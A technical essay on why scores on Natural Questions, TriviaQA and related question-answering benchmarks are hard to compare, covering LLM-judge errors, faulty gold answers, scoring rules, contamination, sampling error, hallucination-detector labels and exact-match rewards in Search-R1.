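Let $s$ be a model's true score, $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\beta$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The measured score is

$$m=s(1-\beta)+(1-s)\alpha.$$

If a judge's error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for two models, the measured gap between the models is the true gap multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$. With $\alpha=\beta=0.08$, the judge would measure a true lead of 5 points as 4.2. The models' order can change only when the error rates differ from one model to the other, as they did with Bing Chat's long answers.

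Ielanskyi and colleagues make a similar argument about tests of uncertainty estimates, and add that a judge's verdict can change with the prompt, the choice of model, or a rerun of the same judge. They recommend averaging the results of several judges with different prompts. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation in their results. They also showed that researchers can make a method look better by choosing how to score it. One simple method ranked among the top three in 12.5% of comparisons under the averaged judges, but in 50% when they picked the scoring rule that favored it most.

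### What a judge does with a bad answer key

Most judge prompts present the gold answer as correct, so a judge that follows instructions will reject "Ascension Day" when the gold answer is "Pentecost", and "Thomas Edison" when it is "John Fitch". Kamalloo and colleagues found that their judges accepted most of the correct answers that exact match had rejected over wording or level of detail, but did nearly as badly as exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers. The judges also did poorly on questions with a list of possible answers. The InstructGPT judge still rejected 149 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed, and GPT-4 rejected 137.

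A judge has its own knowledge and could in principle overrule a wrong gold answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how often that happens. They replaced correct gold answers with wrong ones and wrote two responses to each question, one agreeing with the original answer and one with the replacement. A judge that follows the replacement should accept only the second response. Some replacements were random names of the same type, such as Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football, in place of the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. Others were plausible, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

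The table shows the share of verdicts on NQ-open that followed the key.

| Judge | Correct key | Random wrong key | Plausible wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6% | 64.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.5% | 69.7% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 98.7% | 91.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 98.3% |

The main error was rejecting responses that agreed with the replacement key. If all of Llama's errors under the random keys were of this kind, it rejected about seven in ten such responses. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge already treated as correct, so the cause was a conflict between the key and the judge's knowledge. More detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt didn't solve it.

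Lee, Hwang and colleagues count every departure from the key as a failure, which is right for their experiment. If the key were wrong, though, a judge that departed from it would sometimes accept a correct answer that the key would reject. Real mistakes in these benchmarks look more like the plausible replacements than the random ones, since John Fitch was an inventor and Beijing did host a Winter Olympics. With plausible replacements, GPT-5 followed the key 98.3% of the time, so a strong judge will reproduce nearly all of the key's errors. A weaker judge will correct some of them, but only where it has learned the right fact, and it may also overrule a correct key because what it learned is out of date.

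### Judge prompts that disagree

Judge prompts also differ in what they count as correct. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' prompt accepts aliases, abbreviations and date formats, but gives no credit for "broader or narrower answers". Taken literally, this rejects "1979" when the gold answer is "June 1979", and "June 1979" when the gold answer is "1979", even if June is correct. The judge in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) follows nearly the opposite rules. It accepts answers that cover only part of the gold answer or go beyond it, accepts "correct vagueness", and may occasionally overrule the gold answer based on its own knowledge.

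One question asks when the Second World War ended, and its gold answer is "Sep 2, 1945". Li and colleagues list "1945" as correct under their rules, but the ban on broader answers would make it wrong.

List questions show the same conflict. The prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) contains worked examples in which the gold answer is the names of Barack Obama's two daughters. *Why Don't You Know?* counts a response to a question with several answers as correct if every item it gives is in the accepted set. The last column assumes that an NQ-open key stores the two names as separate gold answers, as it does with the Beatles.

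| Response | *Over-Searching* | *Why Don't You Know?* | Exact match on NQ-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha | correct | correct | 0 |
| Malia | wrong | correct | 1 |
| Malia, Sasha, and Susan | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The incomplete answer "Malia" passes under one judge prompt and fails under the other, and it is the only answer that exact match accepts. The *Over-Searching* prompt also accepts a hedged response if it settles on the right names, but rejects one that wavers between two pairs of names. Because each of these rules is defensible, a score from an LLM judge means little unless the report also gives the prompt.

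### Writing questions that are easier to grade

Another approach is to change the questions instead of the scorer. OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, with *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The paper describes Natural Questions and TriviaQA as saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. When SimpleQA came out, GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on it.

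*HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark for false statements by models, lists SimpleQA's requirements for a question. The question must have a single answer that doesn't change over time and is supported by evidence, be hard for leading models, and have been answerable in 2023. These rules deal with most of the problems in the previous two sections before scoring starts. An LLM judge grades the answers, which is easier because each question has only one right answer.

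SimpleQA also has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $a$ the number attempted and $c$ the number answered correctly. OpenAI reports $c/N$, the share of all questions answered correctly, and $c/a$, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Their harmonic mean is

$$F=\frac{2c}{N+a}.$$

Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on the other 60, while the second declines 50 and gets 10 wrong. Exact match on NQ-open would give both 40%. Counting only attempted questions, the first model scores 40% and the second 80%. Their $F$ scores, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, are 0.40 and 0.53.

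The combined score still rewards some guessing. One more attempt raises $F$ on average whenever its probability $p$ of being right is greater than $F/2$, which is 27% for the cautious model. A model trained to maximise $F$ would therefore still give many answers that it had reason to think were wrong. The separate figure for attempted questions shows this behaviour more clearly than the combined score does.

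Using a language model to detect refusals also introduces errors. In *Over-Searching*, a person checked GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on whether a response had declined to answer, and agreed with only 84% of them. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had classified an answer as a refusal.

#### Wrong keys in a hard benchmark

SimpleQA has wrong gold answers too. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) gives this as one reason for replacing it with 1,000 of its questions, some of them rewritten, and a revised grading prompt. The new gold answers are cleaner, but scores are less precise because there are fewer questions. Near a score of 50%, the sampling error is about 3 points either way, compared with 1.5 for the full SimpleQA.

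Choosing questions because models fail them tends to raise the share with wrong gold answers, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the gold answer is wrong. Suppose 2% of the draft questions have a wrong gold answer and a model knows the answer to 90% of the rest. If the builders keep only the questions the model appears to fail, they keep all of the 2% and another 9.8%, so about one in six of the questions they keep has a wrong gold answer. Careful checking can remove these, but a hard benchmark needs much more of it than an easy one.

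#### What the stricter rules leave out

Most of the questions in Natural Questions would break SimpleQA's rules, which require each question to have a single answer that doesn't change over time. AmbigQA's annotators found more than one answer to about half of the NQ-open questions, and around a sixth have answers that can change. A SimpleQA score therefore doesn't measure how a model handles a vague query, a request for a list or a question about who holds an office today.

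*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests a model's memory partly with questions on topics that many users have shown interest in, to keep some connection with what people ask. Wikipedia must support every answer. But the benchmark includes only questions that state a date or ask about facts that never change. This rule allows "Who was the US president in 1995?" but not "Who is the US president?" Of the remaining questions, the benchmark keeps only those that models found difficult.

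## Can scores from different model reports be compared?

Scores from different reports are comparable only if the teams used the same questions, the same kind of prompt and the same scoring rule, and often they didn't. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Google's Gemma 3 27B a score of 36.1% on Natural Questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the same model 49.2%, and gives Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model less than a third as large, 36.7%. Gemma is therefore 12.5 points ahead of Llama in the Allen Institute's tests, but slightly behind it if Google's score for Gemma is used instead. All of these scores are for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

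### One model, two scores

Three Gemma models appear in both reports, with these scores on Natural Questions.

| Base model | Google's report | *Olmo 3* | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 | 40.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.7 | 47.1 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.1 | 49.2 | 13.1 |

Both teams put five example questions in the prompt, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference, but the scoring rule probably does. The Allen Institute uses token F1 and cuts off each response after 50 tokens. Google calls its measure "accuracy" and doesn't state the matching rule or which questions it used. In Kamalloo and colleagues' results for all of NQ-open, the ten systems that search Wikipedia scored about 7 to 8 points higher on token F1 than on exact match. InstructGPT scored 15 to 17 points higher on the sample of 301 questions. If Google used exact match, the difference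 in scoring rules could account for the whole gap.

The Gemma models rank in the same order in both reports, so comparisons within one report are much safer than comparisons across reports, which are guesswork even when the settings look alike. For example, Mistral reports 29.9% for Ministral 3 14B and Google reports 31.4% for Gemma 3 12B, both with five examples. A reader can't tell whether the 1.5-point difference comes from the models or from the scorers.

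The gap between two models can also vary even when reports rank them in the same order. In *Olmo 3*, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B is 2.9 points ahead of Qwen3 8B on Natural Questions. In *Beyond Math and Code*, which tested the instruction-tuned versions and accepted a match in either direction, Llama is 14 points ahead, 44.9% to 30.9%.

When one team repeats a test with its own software, the scores change little. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a later report from the Allen Institute, Olmo 3 scored 32.5 on Natural Questions, against 32.6 in the earlier report, and Qwen3 scored 33.8 both times. The institute had already standardised its tests for its previous generation of models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a standard called OLMES, which fixes the set of questions, the number used, and five hand-picked examples for the prompt.

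*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models from an institute in Abu Dhabi, also tests its own models and its competitors' with the same program because scores are "sensitive to implementation details". Some differences remain. The unfinished K2-Horizon models had already seen conversations and instructions during training, so the paper warns that they have an advantage over ordinary base models and a disadvantage against finished ones. The team also changed its test procedure partway through training, and the paper tells readers not to treat the resulting jumps in its graphs as progress.

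### What "TriviaQA" can refer to

The TriviaQA loading script on Hugging Face's *trivia qa* page offers eight versions, which differ in whether the questions come from the filtered or unfiltered release, whether the documents are included, and which kind of document they are. Evaluations labelled "TriviaQA" therefore use very different sets of questions.

| Evaluation | Questions | How it scores them |
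|---|---|---|
| The usual open-domain test set | 11,313 | Exact match with any alias |
| *Beyond Math and Code* | 17,944 | Containment in either direction |
| EvalScope, default settings | 7,993 | Containment, with a Wikipedia article in the prompt |
| aiXamine | 9,280 | A judge, counting only attempted answers |
| *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* | 500 | Containment |

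*Beyond Math and Code* tested each model on 40,964 questions from five benchmarks but doesn't list the number from TriviaQA. Subtracting the 3,610 in NQ-open, 14,267 in PopQA, 4,326 in SimpleQA and 817 in TruthfulQA leaves exactly 17,944, the size of TriviaQA's combined development set, in which many questions appear twice. The unfiltered development set has only 11,313 questions, so if it includes all the filtered ones, at least 6,600 of the 17,944 are duplicates. The paper's comparisons between its own models are fair, but its TriviaQA scores give double weight to questions with both kinds of documents.

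By default, EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, puts a Wikipedia article before each question, so its score measures reading comprehension and is little evidence of what the model remembers. Its documentation gives an average prompt length of about 53,500 characters. aiXamine, an evaluation platform, has a judge decide whether the model admitted that it didn't know, and reports accuracy only on the questions that the model attempted. A model that declines the hard questions can therefore score higher there than on the usual test. aiXamine also uses 9,280 questions, which doesn't match the size of any version on the dataset's card.

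NQ-open has fewer versions, but its split names can be confusing. Hugging Face's *NQ-Open* page lists the 3,610 questions as the "validation" split, while most papers call them the test set. Scores reported on "the validation set" and "the test set" are probably for the same questions.

#### Prompts, stopping points and software

The research group EleutherAI maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. Two teams can both use it and still score their models differently. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, a configuration file defines each task. The file can inherit settings from another file and override some of them, and it can call the user's own code to write the prompt, process the questions, compute the scores and average them.

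A useful description of a test setup is specific. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which uses a newer multilingual set of trivia questions, gives the evaluation harness version (0.4.11) and says the prompts contained no examples. The team ran every model with and without its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

The point where the software cuts off a response matters most for base models, which continue text and may invent and answer another question after the first. Exact match would reject the whole response unless the software cut it at the end of the first line. But if the software stopped at the first comma, "Tulsa, Oklahoma" would become "Tulsa" and fail. Under containment match, a higher token limit helps the model because a longer response is more likely to include a gold answer. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language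 models* allows 400 tokens, eight times the limit in *Olmo 3*.

#### Multiple-choice versions

The Allen Institute also turned Natural Questions into a multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 27B scored 82.0 on this version and 49.2 on the original. Listing the possible answers removes most problems with answer wording and makes it easier to guess what a vague question means, but it also lets a model choose the right answer by elimination.

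Changing the question format can change how models rank. In *Olmo 3*, Seed 36B came last of the 12 larger models on the original questions, with 30.7, and fourth on the multiple-choice version, with 81.4. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Kimi Linear was ninth of ten models on the original and second on multiple choice, but on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* it was second on the original and ninth on multiple choice. Knowledge alone can't explain both results, so part of each score must reflect how well the model handles the format.

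### Why example questions raise the score

Kamalloo and colleagues tested InstructGPT on all 3,610 NQ-open questions. By exact match, it scored 14.6% with no examples in the prompt and 29.9% with 64 examples. The examples came from the training set, so they contained almost none of the facts in the test questions.

The examples show the model what an answer should look like. Without them, it is likely to answer in a full sentence, which exact match marks wrong. After 64 questions that are each answered with a short phrase, it is most likely to give another short phrase. Annotators wrote the training answers under the same guidelines as the test answers, so the examples also show how much detail to give. On the sample of 301 questions, the examples raised InstructGPT's token F1 from 27.5 to 50.5, although human judges saw little improvement.

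*IRC-Bench* (2026) found a similar effect on a different task, in which a model must name the person, place or thing that someone describes in a personal recollection. Adding examples to the prompt improved exact match for models of every size. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their scores, from 25.7% to 18.9% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 13.9% to 6.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning Llama on the task raised its score to 38.9%, above the 31.6% that the much stronger GPT-4o scored with examples. Fine-tuning probably taught Llama more than the form of the answers, but the result shows how much training on one task can raise a small model's score on it.

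Exact-match scores therefore can't be compared when one model saw five examples in the prompt and the other saw none. The difference should be smaller with an LLM judge, which accepts full sentences. *Search From the Start* tests its fine-tuned models with no examples and uses a judge to grade their answers.

### Test questions that resemble the training questions

Practice on the benchmark's own training questions helps even more, because many test questions are nearly identical to them. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for test answers that also occur as answers in the training set. For each of 1,000 test questions per benchmark, they then had three experts read up to 50 training questions with similar answers to find any with the same meaning.

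| Overlap with the training set | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions whose answer also occurs in the training set | 63.6% | 71.7% |
| Test questions with a near-duplicate in the training set | 32.5% | 33.6% |

About four fifths of the near-duplicates differ by only a word or two. For example, the test set has "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Others are harder to recognise, such as two TriviaQA questions about Lindisfarne, one of which describes it as the name of a 1970s folk-rock band. In Natural Questions, test questions with near-duplicates have an average of 2.8 each, which is unsurprising for a random split of queries typed into the same search engine.

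Lewis and colleagues then divided the test questions into three groups and compared systems' exact-match scores on each. DPR and FiD search Wikipedia, while T5 and BART are closed-book models trained on the benchmark's questions. The remaining system finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer, so it has no knowledge beyond the training set.

| Benchmark and system | All questions | Near-duplicate in training set | Only the answer in training set | Neither |
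|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: FiD | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| Natural Questions: DPR | 41.3% | 69.4% | 34.6% | 19.3% |
| Natural Questions: T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Natural Questions: BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Natural Questions: copying the nearest training answer | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| TriviaQA: FiD | 67.6% | 87.5% | 66.9% | 42.8% |
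| TriviaQA: BART | 26.7% | 67.3% | 16.3% | 0.8% |
| TriviaQA: copying the nearest training answer | 28.9% | 81.5% | 11.2% | 0.0% |

BART did no better than the system that copies answers. Based on the overlap shares, about 70% of the Natural Questions test questions that T5 answered correctly had a near-duplicate in the training set. The share was about 85% for BART and about 45% for FiD, which retrieves passages to help it answer.

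Memorisation doesn't explain the whole drop between the groups. Answers that appear in both sets tend to be common ones, such as countries, small numbers and famous people, so the questions in the last column are also about more obscure things.

#### Does this affect models that only see a few examples?

A language model given five examples in its prompt may also have trained on the benchmark's other 87,920 training questions, because developers often add question-and-answer data to a model's training text, as the Allen Institute did with general-knowledge questions for Olmo 3. If that data includes the benchmark's training questions, the model has in effect seen a third of the test, even if the developer removed every test question.

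In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta checked whether test questions appeared in the model's training text. It counted a question as contaminated if a large enough share of its tokens fell inside eight-token sequences that also occurred in that text. By this measure, 52% of Natural Questions was contaminated, but this had virtually no effect on the score. For two other benchmarks, PiQA and HellaSwag, Meta estimated both high contamination and a large gain in score from it.

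The result for Natural Questions is plausible because the method finds a question's wording, not its answer. Thousands of people type these queries, and a forum post that asks one may not include the answer. The method can also miss rewordings, such as the two questions about *A Goofy Movie*, which share only six words in a row. Meta's estimate is therefore reassuring about exact copies of the test questions in one family of models, but it doesn't show whether near-duplicates raise scores.

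Learning an answer from a Wikipedia article is different, because a closed-book test is supposed to measure that kind of learning. Olmo 3's training text includes a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, which must contain many of the facts that the annotators highlighted.

### How high could a perfect system score?

A system that always gave a correct and current answer would still score below 100%, because some gold answers are wrong or out of date and some correct answers are missing from the key. The earlier estimates for NQ-open were about 8% wrong and up to 7% outdated by 2021. If no question has both faults, the system would agree with the key on about 85% of questions. If the faults overlap completely, it would agree on 92%. String matching also rejected 15% to 24% of the correct answers to Natural Questions in Wang and colleagues' study, which would lower the system's score to between about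 65% and 78%.

That range is only an illustration, since the estimates come from different samples, years and definitions of "wrong". The studies of the annotations don't narrow the range. Google found 84% of short answers acceptable, but that figure is for single annotations. NQ-open accepts an answer from any of five annotators, so a correct answer can still score when one annotator made a mistake, as long as another marked it. The 76% that Google treats as a human upper bound is for a different task, in which the page is supplied and giving no answer is allowed.

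A system can also score above the estimated ceiling. One trained on the benchmark's own questions learns the expected wording and may even learn some of the key's mistakes. On TriviaQA, about 1.8% of the keys are wrong and string matching rejects about a tenth of correct answers, so a perfect system should score about 88%. GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% under Ma and Hewitt's version of containment match. The ceiling therefore depends on both the scoring method and the system.

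The Olmo 3 team makes the general point that some benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the models' error rates approach the rate of labelling errors. TriviaQA has reached that point for the strongest models. Natural Questions probably hasn't for most open base models, but a model's distance from 100% there still exaggerates how much it has left to learn.

### When is a gap too small to matter?

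Even with identical settings and a perfect key, a score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model would get a share $p$ of all such questions right, and the test has $n$ of them, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 50% on the 3,610 questions of NQ-open, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/3610}\approx 0.0083$, or 0.83 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.6 points either way. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 0.83 points, the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt2$ times as large, or about 1.2 points, so the gap has to exceed 2.3 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

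| Number of questions | Standard error at 50% | 95% margin for one score | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,313 (TriviaQA) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 3,610 (NQ-open) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 301 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 8.0 |

Scores and rankings can change when models are tested on only a sample of the questions. In Kamalloo and colleagues' results, DPR scored 40.9% on all of NQ-open but 45.9% on a random sample of 301 questions. R2-D2 was 0.9 points ahead of EMDR² on the full set but 0.4 points behind on the sample. *Search From the Start* reports a margin with each score, such as 18.6 ± 1.7 on Natural Questions. A margin of that size corresponds to about 2,000 questions.

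The last column of the table is too strict if both models answered the same questions, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the first model gets right and $c$ the share that only the second gets right. The gap is $b-c$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose two models score 51% and 49% on NQ-open, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. Then $b=0.11$, $c=0.09$, and the standard error is 0.74 points, so the 2-point gap is 2.7 standard errors and probably real. With the same amount of disagreement, a 1-point gap would be 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. This calculation requires both models' results on each question, so a reader with only the two reported percentages has to use the larger threshold.

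By that threshold, the 1.5-point gap between Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B is too small to show a difference, even if Google and Mistral scored the models the same way. The same goes for the 0.2-point gap between Gemma 3 27B and Olmo 3 32B in *Olmo 3*. Google's score for Gemma 3 27B differs from the Allen Institute's by 13 points, which is far above the threshold, but that gap comes from the scoring rule. More questions would reduce the sampling error but would not remove a difference like that.

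Scores also vary during training for reasons the formula doesn't cover. During training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell by about 28 points and recovered by the next saved version. The Olmo 3 team measured this kind of noise by testing the last 50 saved versions of an older model. It then replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where it could, and dropped some benchmarks it found too noisy.

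### Reports without either benchmark

Some developers no longer report these scores. Google gave both for its Gemma 3 base models in 2025, but *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes neither. It covers finished models and concentrates on mathematics, science, programming, following instructions, long documents and tool use. Its closest tests of factual knowledge are multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the largest Gemma 4 model scored 19.5% without search and 26.5% with it.

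K2-Horizon's developers tested their models throughout training, when base-model benchmarks are most useful, but they also left out Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They used two multiple-choice knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, along with tests of reasoning, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following. In its main results for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute kept Natural Questions but not TriviaQA, and used questions from *Jeopardy!* for a similar purpose.

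Multiple-choice tests avoid most of the problems with gold answers, but they measure whether a model can recognise an answer, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA require it to produce one. Google's published figures therefore don't show whether Gemma 4 remembers more facts than Gemma 3. Finding out requires running both models on the same questions with the same scorer.

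## What happens when the gold answers are used to train models or to label their errors?

Researchers also use the gold answers of Natural Questions and TriviaQA to decide which of a model's responses are hallucinations (confident false statements) and to reward models during training. Scoring errors matter more in these uses than in a results table, because they can change which hallucination detector looks best and can lead a model to word its answers the way an annotator did.

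### From gold answer to hallucination label

A hallucination detector predicts whether a response is wrong without seeing the gold answers. To test one, researchers ask a language model benchmark questions. A scorer compares each response with the gold answers and labels it "correct" or "hallucinated". The detector then gives each response a number for how likely it is to be wrong, and the researchers measure how well these numbers separate the two groups. They usually use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "hallucinated" response gets a higher number than a randomly chosen "correct" one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

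Some detectors also learn from the labels. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o check models' responses to 6,557 TriviaQA questions against all the listed aliases. They trained a classifier on 80% of the questions to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the responding model's internal activations. On the other 20%, the classifier matched the verdict about 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common label would have matched it 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

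Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are truly correct, and the scorer rejects 10 of those and accepts 2 wrong ones.

| | Labelled "correct" | Labelled "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Truly wrong | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The model's score drops from 70% to 62%, which is a modest error. But 10 of the 38 "wrong" labels, or 26%, are mistakes, and those labels are used to test detectors. A detector that flags exactly the 30 truly wrong answers makes no mistakes, yet its AUROC against these labels is 0.85. There are 38 × 62 = 2,356 pairs of a "wrong" answer and a "correct" one. The detector orders 1,680 pairs the way the labels do, ties on 656 and reverses 20. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 2,008/2,356.

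A second detector flags the same 30 answers and the 10 correct ones that the scorer rejected, perhaps because those 10 are long and both the detector and the scorer penalise length.

| Detector | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with the scorer's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only the wrong answers | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Also flags the 10 rejected correct answers | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The worse detector now looks much better. Random labelling errors would not have this effect. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if each label has the same chance $p$ of being flipped, then

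$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=\text{AUROC}\cdot(1-2p)+p.$$

With $p=0.1$, detectors with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would drop to 0.74 and 0.66 and stay in the same order. The formula is exact when half the answers are wrong. With other proportions, the scores shrink further towards 0.5, but the order still holds. Label errors that depend on the response are a bigger problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that any bias shared by the detector and the scorer shifts AUROC consistently in one direction. Its main example is length, but it suggests that writing style could have the same effect when an LLM judge supplies the labels.

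### Word-overlap labels against a judge

Ielanskyi and colleagues list 11 earlier studies that tested uncertainty estimates on question answering. Five labelled responses with ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures. Another five used an LLM judge, two of them alongside token F1, and one used token F1 alone. ROUGE-L, a common variant, finds the longest sequence of words that the response and the gold answer share in the same order, then computes an F1 from its length. Researchers often count a response as a hallucination if this score is below 0.3.

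That threshold penalises full sentences. TriviaQA's only gold answer to the question about Purim is "Esther". The response "The Book of Esther explains Purim" has six words, one of which matches, so it scores 2/7, or 0.29, and is labelled a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much this matters. It had two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer questions from NQ-open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. It then labelled the responses once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and scored six detectors against each set of labels.

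For a check against people, three annotators graded 200 of Mistral's NQ-open answers. The published percentages fit the following counts.

| Labelling method | Answers labelled as hallucinations | Of these, actually correct | Wrong answers missed, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 100 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91 | 24 | 3 |

The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so error rates on ordinary data should be lower. The judge's labels are a better reference, but about a quarter of the answers it labeled as hallucinations in this sample were correct.

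The next table shows AUROC for four of the six detectors on Mistral's answers. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. EigenScore and eRank are calculated from the model's internal states.

| Detector | NQ-open, ROUGE labels | NQ-open, judge labels | TriviaQA, ROUGE labels | TriviaQA, judge labels |
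|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.843 | 0.627 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.726 | 0.707 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.775 | 0.652 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.851 | 0.645 |

Of the six detectors, semantic entropy ranked fourth on NQ-open and fifth on TriviaQA with ROUGE labels, and first on both with judge labels. The paper reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score on NQ-open, but that is a percentage of the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original 0.852.

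Word-overlap labels can also make a detector look worse than the judge's labels do. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, perplexity scored 0.733 with word-overlap labels and 0.789 with the judge's, while semantic entropy scored 0.769 and 0.832. Adding five example questions to the prompt narrowed the gap between scores under the two kinds of label for most detectors, presumably because the responses became shorter, but Mistral's perplexity results hardly changed.

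The experiments on length support the explanation in the worked example. Responses of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were true. EigenScore's correlation with response length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's NQ-open responses four times, which added no information, raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

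Length is also a real, if limited, sign of error, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With judge labels, the average length of several sampled answers detected Llama's errors on NQ-open as well as semantic entropy did (both 0.730), but did worse on TriviaQA (0.716 against 0.849). A detector that responds to length is therefore not necessarily exploiting the scorer.

Ielanskyi and colleagues showed that a researcher can also make a detector look better by picking the scoring method that favors it most. This helped 13 of the 14 detectors they compared, and it raised the share of comparisons in which answer length alone ranked in the top three from 31.2% to 56.2%. Using a single judge also adds noise. The standard deviation of a detector's AUROC could reach 0.04, about the size of the differences between methods.

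#### What counts as an error?

Studies also differ in how they label the answer "I don't know". *The Illusion of Progress* labels it a hallucination. Deng and colleagues, whose 2026 detector also uses TriviaQA, label it truthful. Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, give it its own category and train a detector to predict all three outcomes. AUROC figures from these papers would not be comparable even if the papers used the same models and questions.

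The labels can also describe a change between two answers. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a model to predict whether revising a draft after a search would repair it, harm it or make no difference. An LLM judge graded the draft and the revision for 134,847 training questions from NQ-open and TriviaQA. In one test setup, revision turned a correct draft into a wrong answer in 3.05% of cases. These labels depend on the choice of judge, as the researchers acknowledge.

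The judge is deterministic and gives most unchanged answers the same verdict twice, so many of its errors cancel out. But if a revision changes "Kate Mulgrew" to her full name and the judge rejects the longer form, the training data labels the revision as harmful when it did no harm. Some of the harm labels are plausibly wrong in this way, but the study didn't measure how many.

### Rewarding a model for matching the key

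In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a higher reward more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used it to teach models to search. The models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, write queries, read three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and then give a final answer. The training questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article.

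The reward is exact match with any of the gold answers, which *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes as typical for search agents. A good search or a sound argument earns no reward unless the final answer matches one of them. Jin and colleagues also tested the trained models by exact match. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Setup | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
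| No training, no search | 13.4% | 40.8% |
| Training with the exact-match reward, no search | 29.7% | 53.9% |
| No training, retrieved passages in the prompt | 34.9% | 58.5% |
| Search-R1: training with the reward and search | 48.0% | 63.8% |

In the second row, training without search more than doubled the Natural Questions score and added 13 points on TriviaQA, whose questions weren't in the training data. These gains can't come from finding better documents. Some of the improvement may come from better reasoning, and some probably comes from learning to give a short answer in the expected form, as InstructGPT did when it saw examples in its prompt. The untrained rows also use the instruction-tuned version of the model, while the trained rows start from the base version.

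Search-R1's training record suggests that changes in the form of the answers explain only part of the gain. In the first 100 steps, the model dropped filler words and its responses became much shorter, but the reward rose only slightly. Most of the increase came later, as the model searched more often. Grading the responses with a judge before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from wording, but Jin and colleagues report only exact-match scores in their main results.

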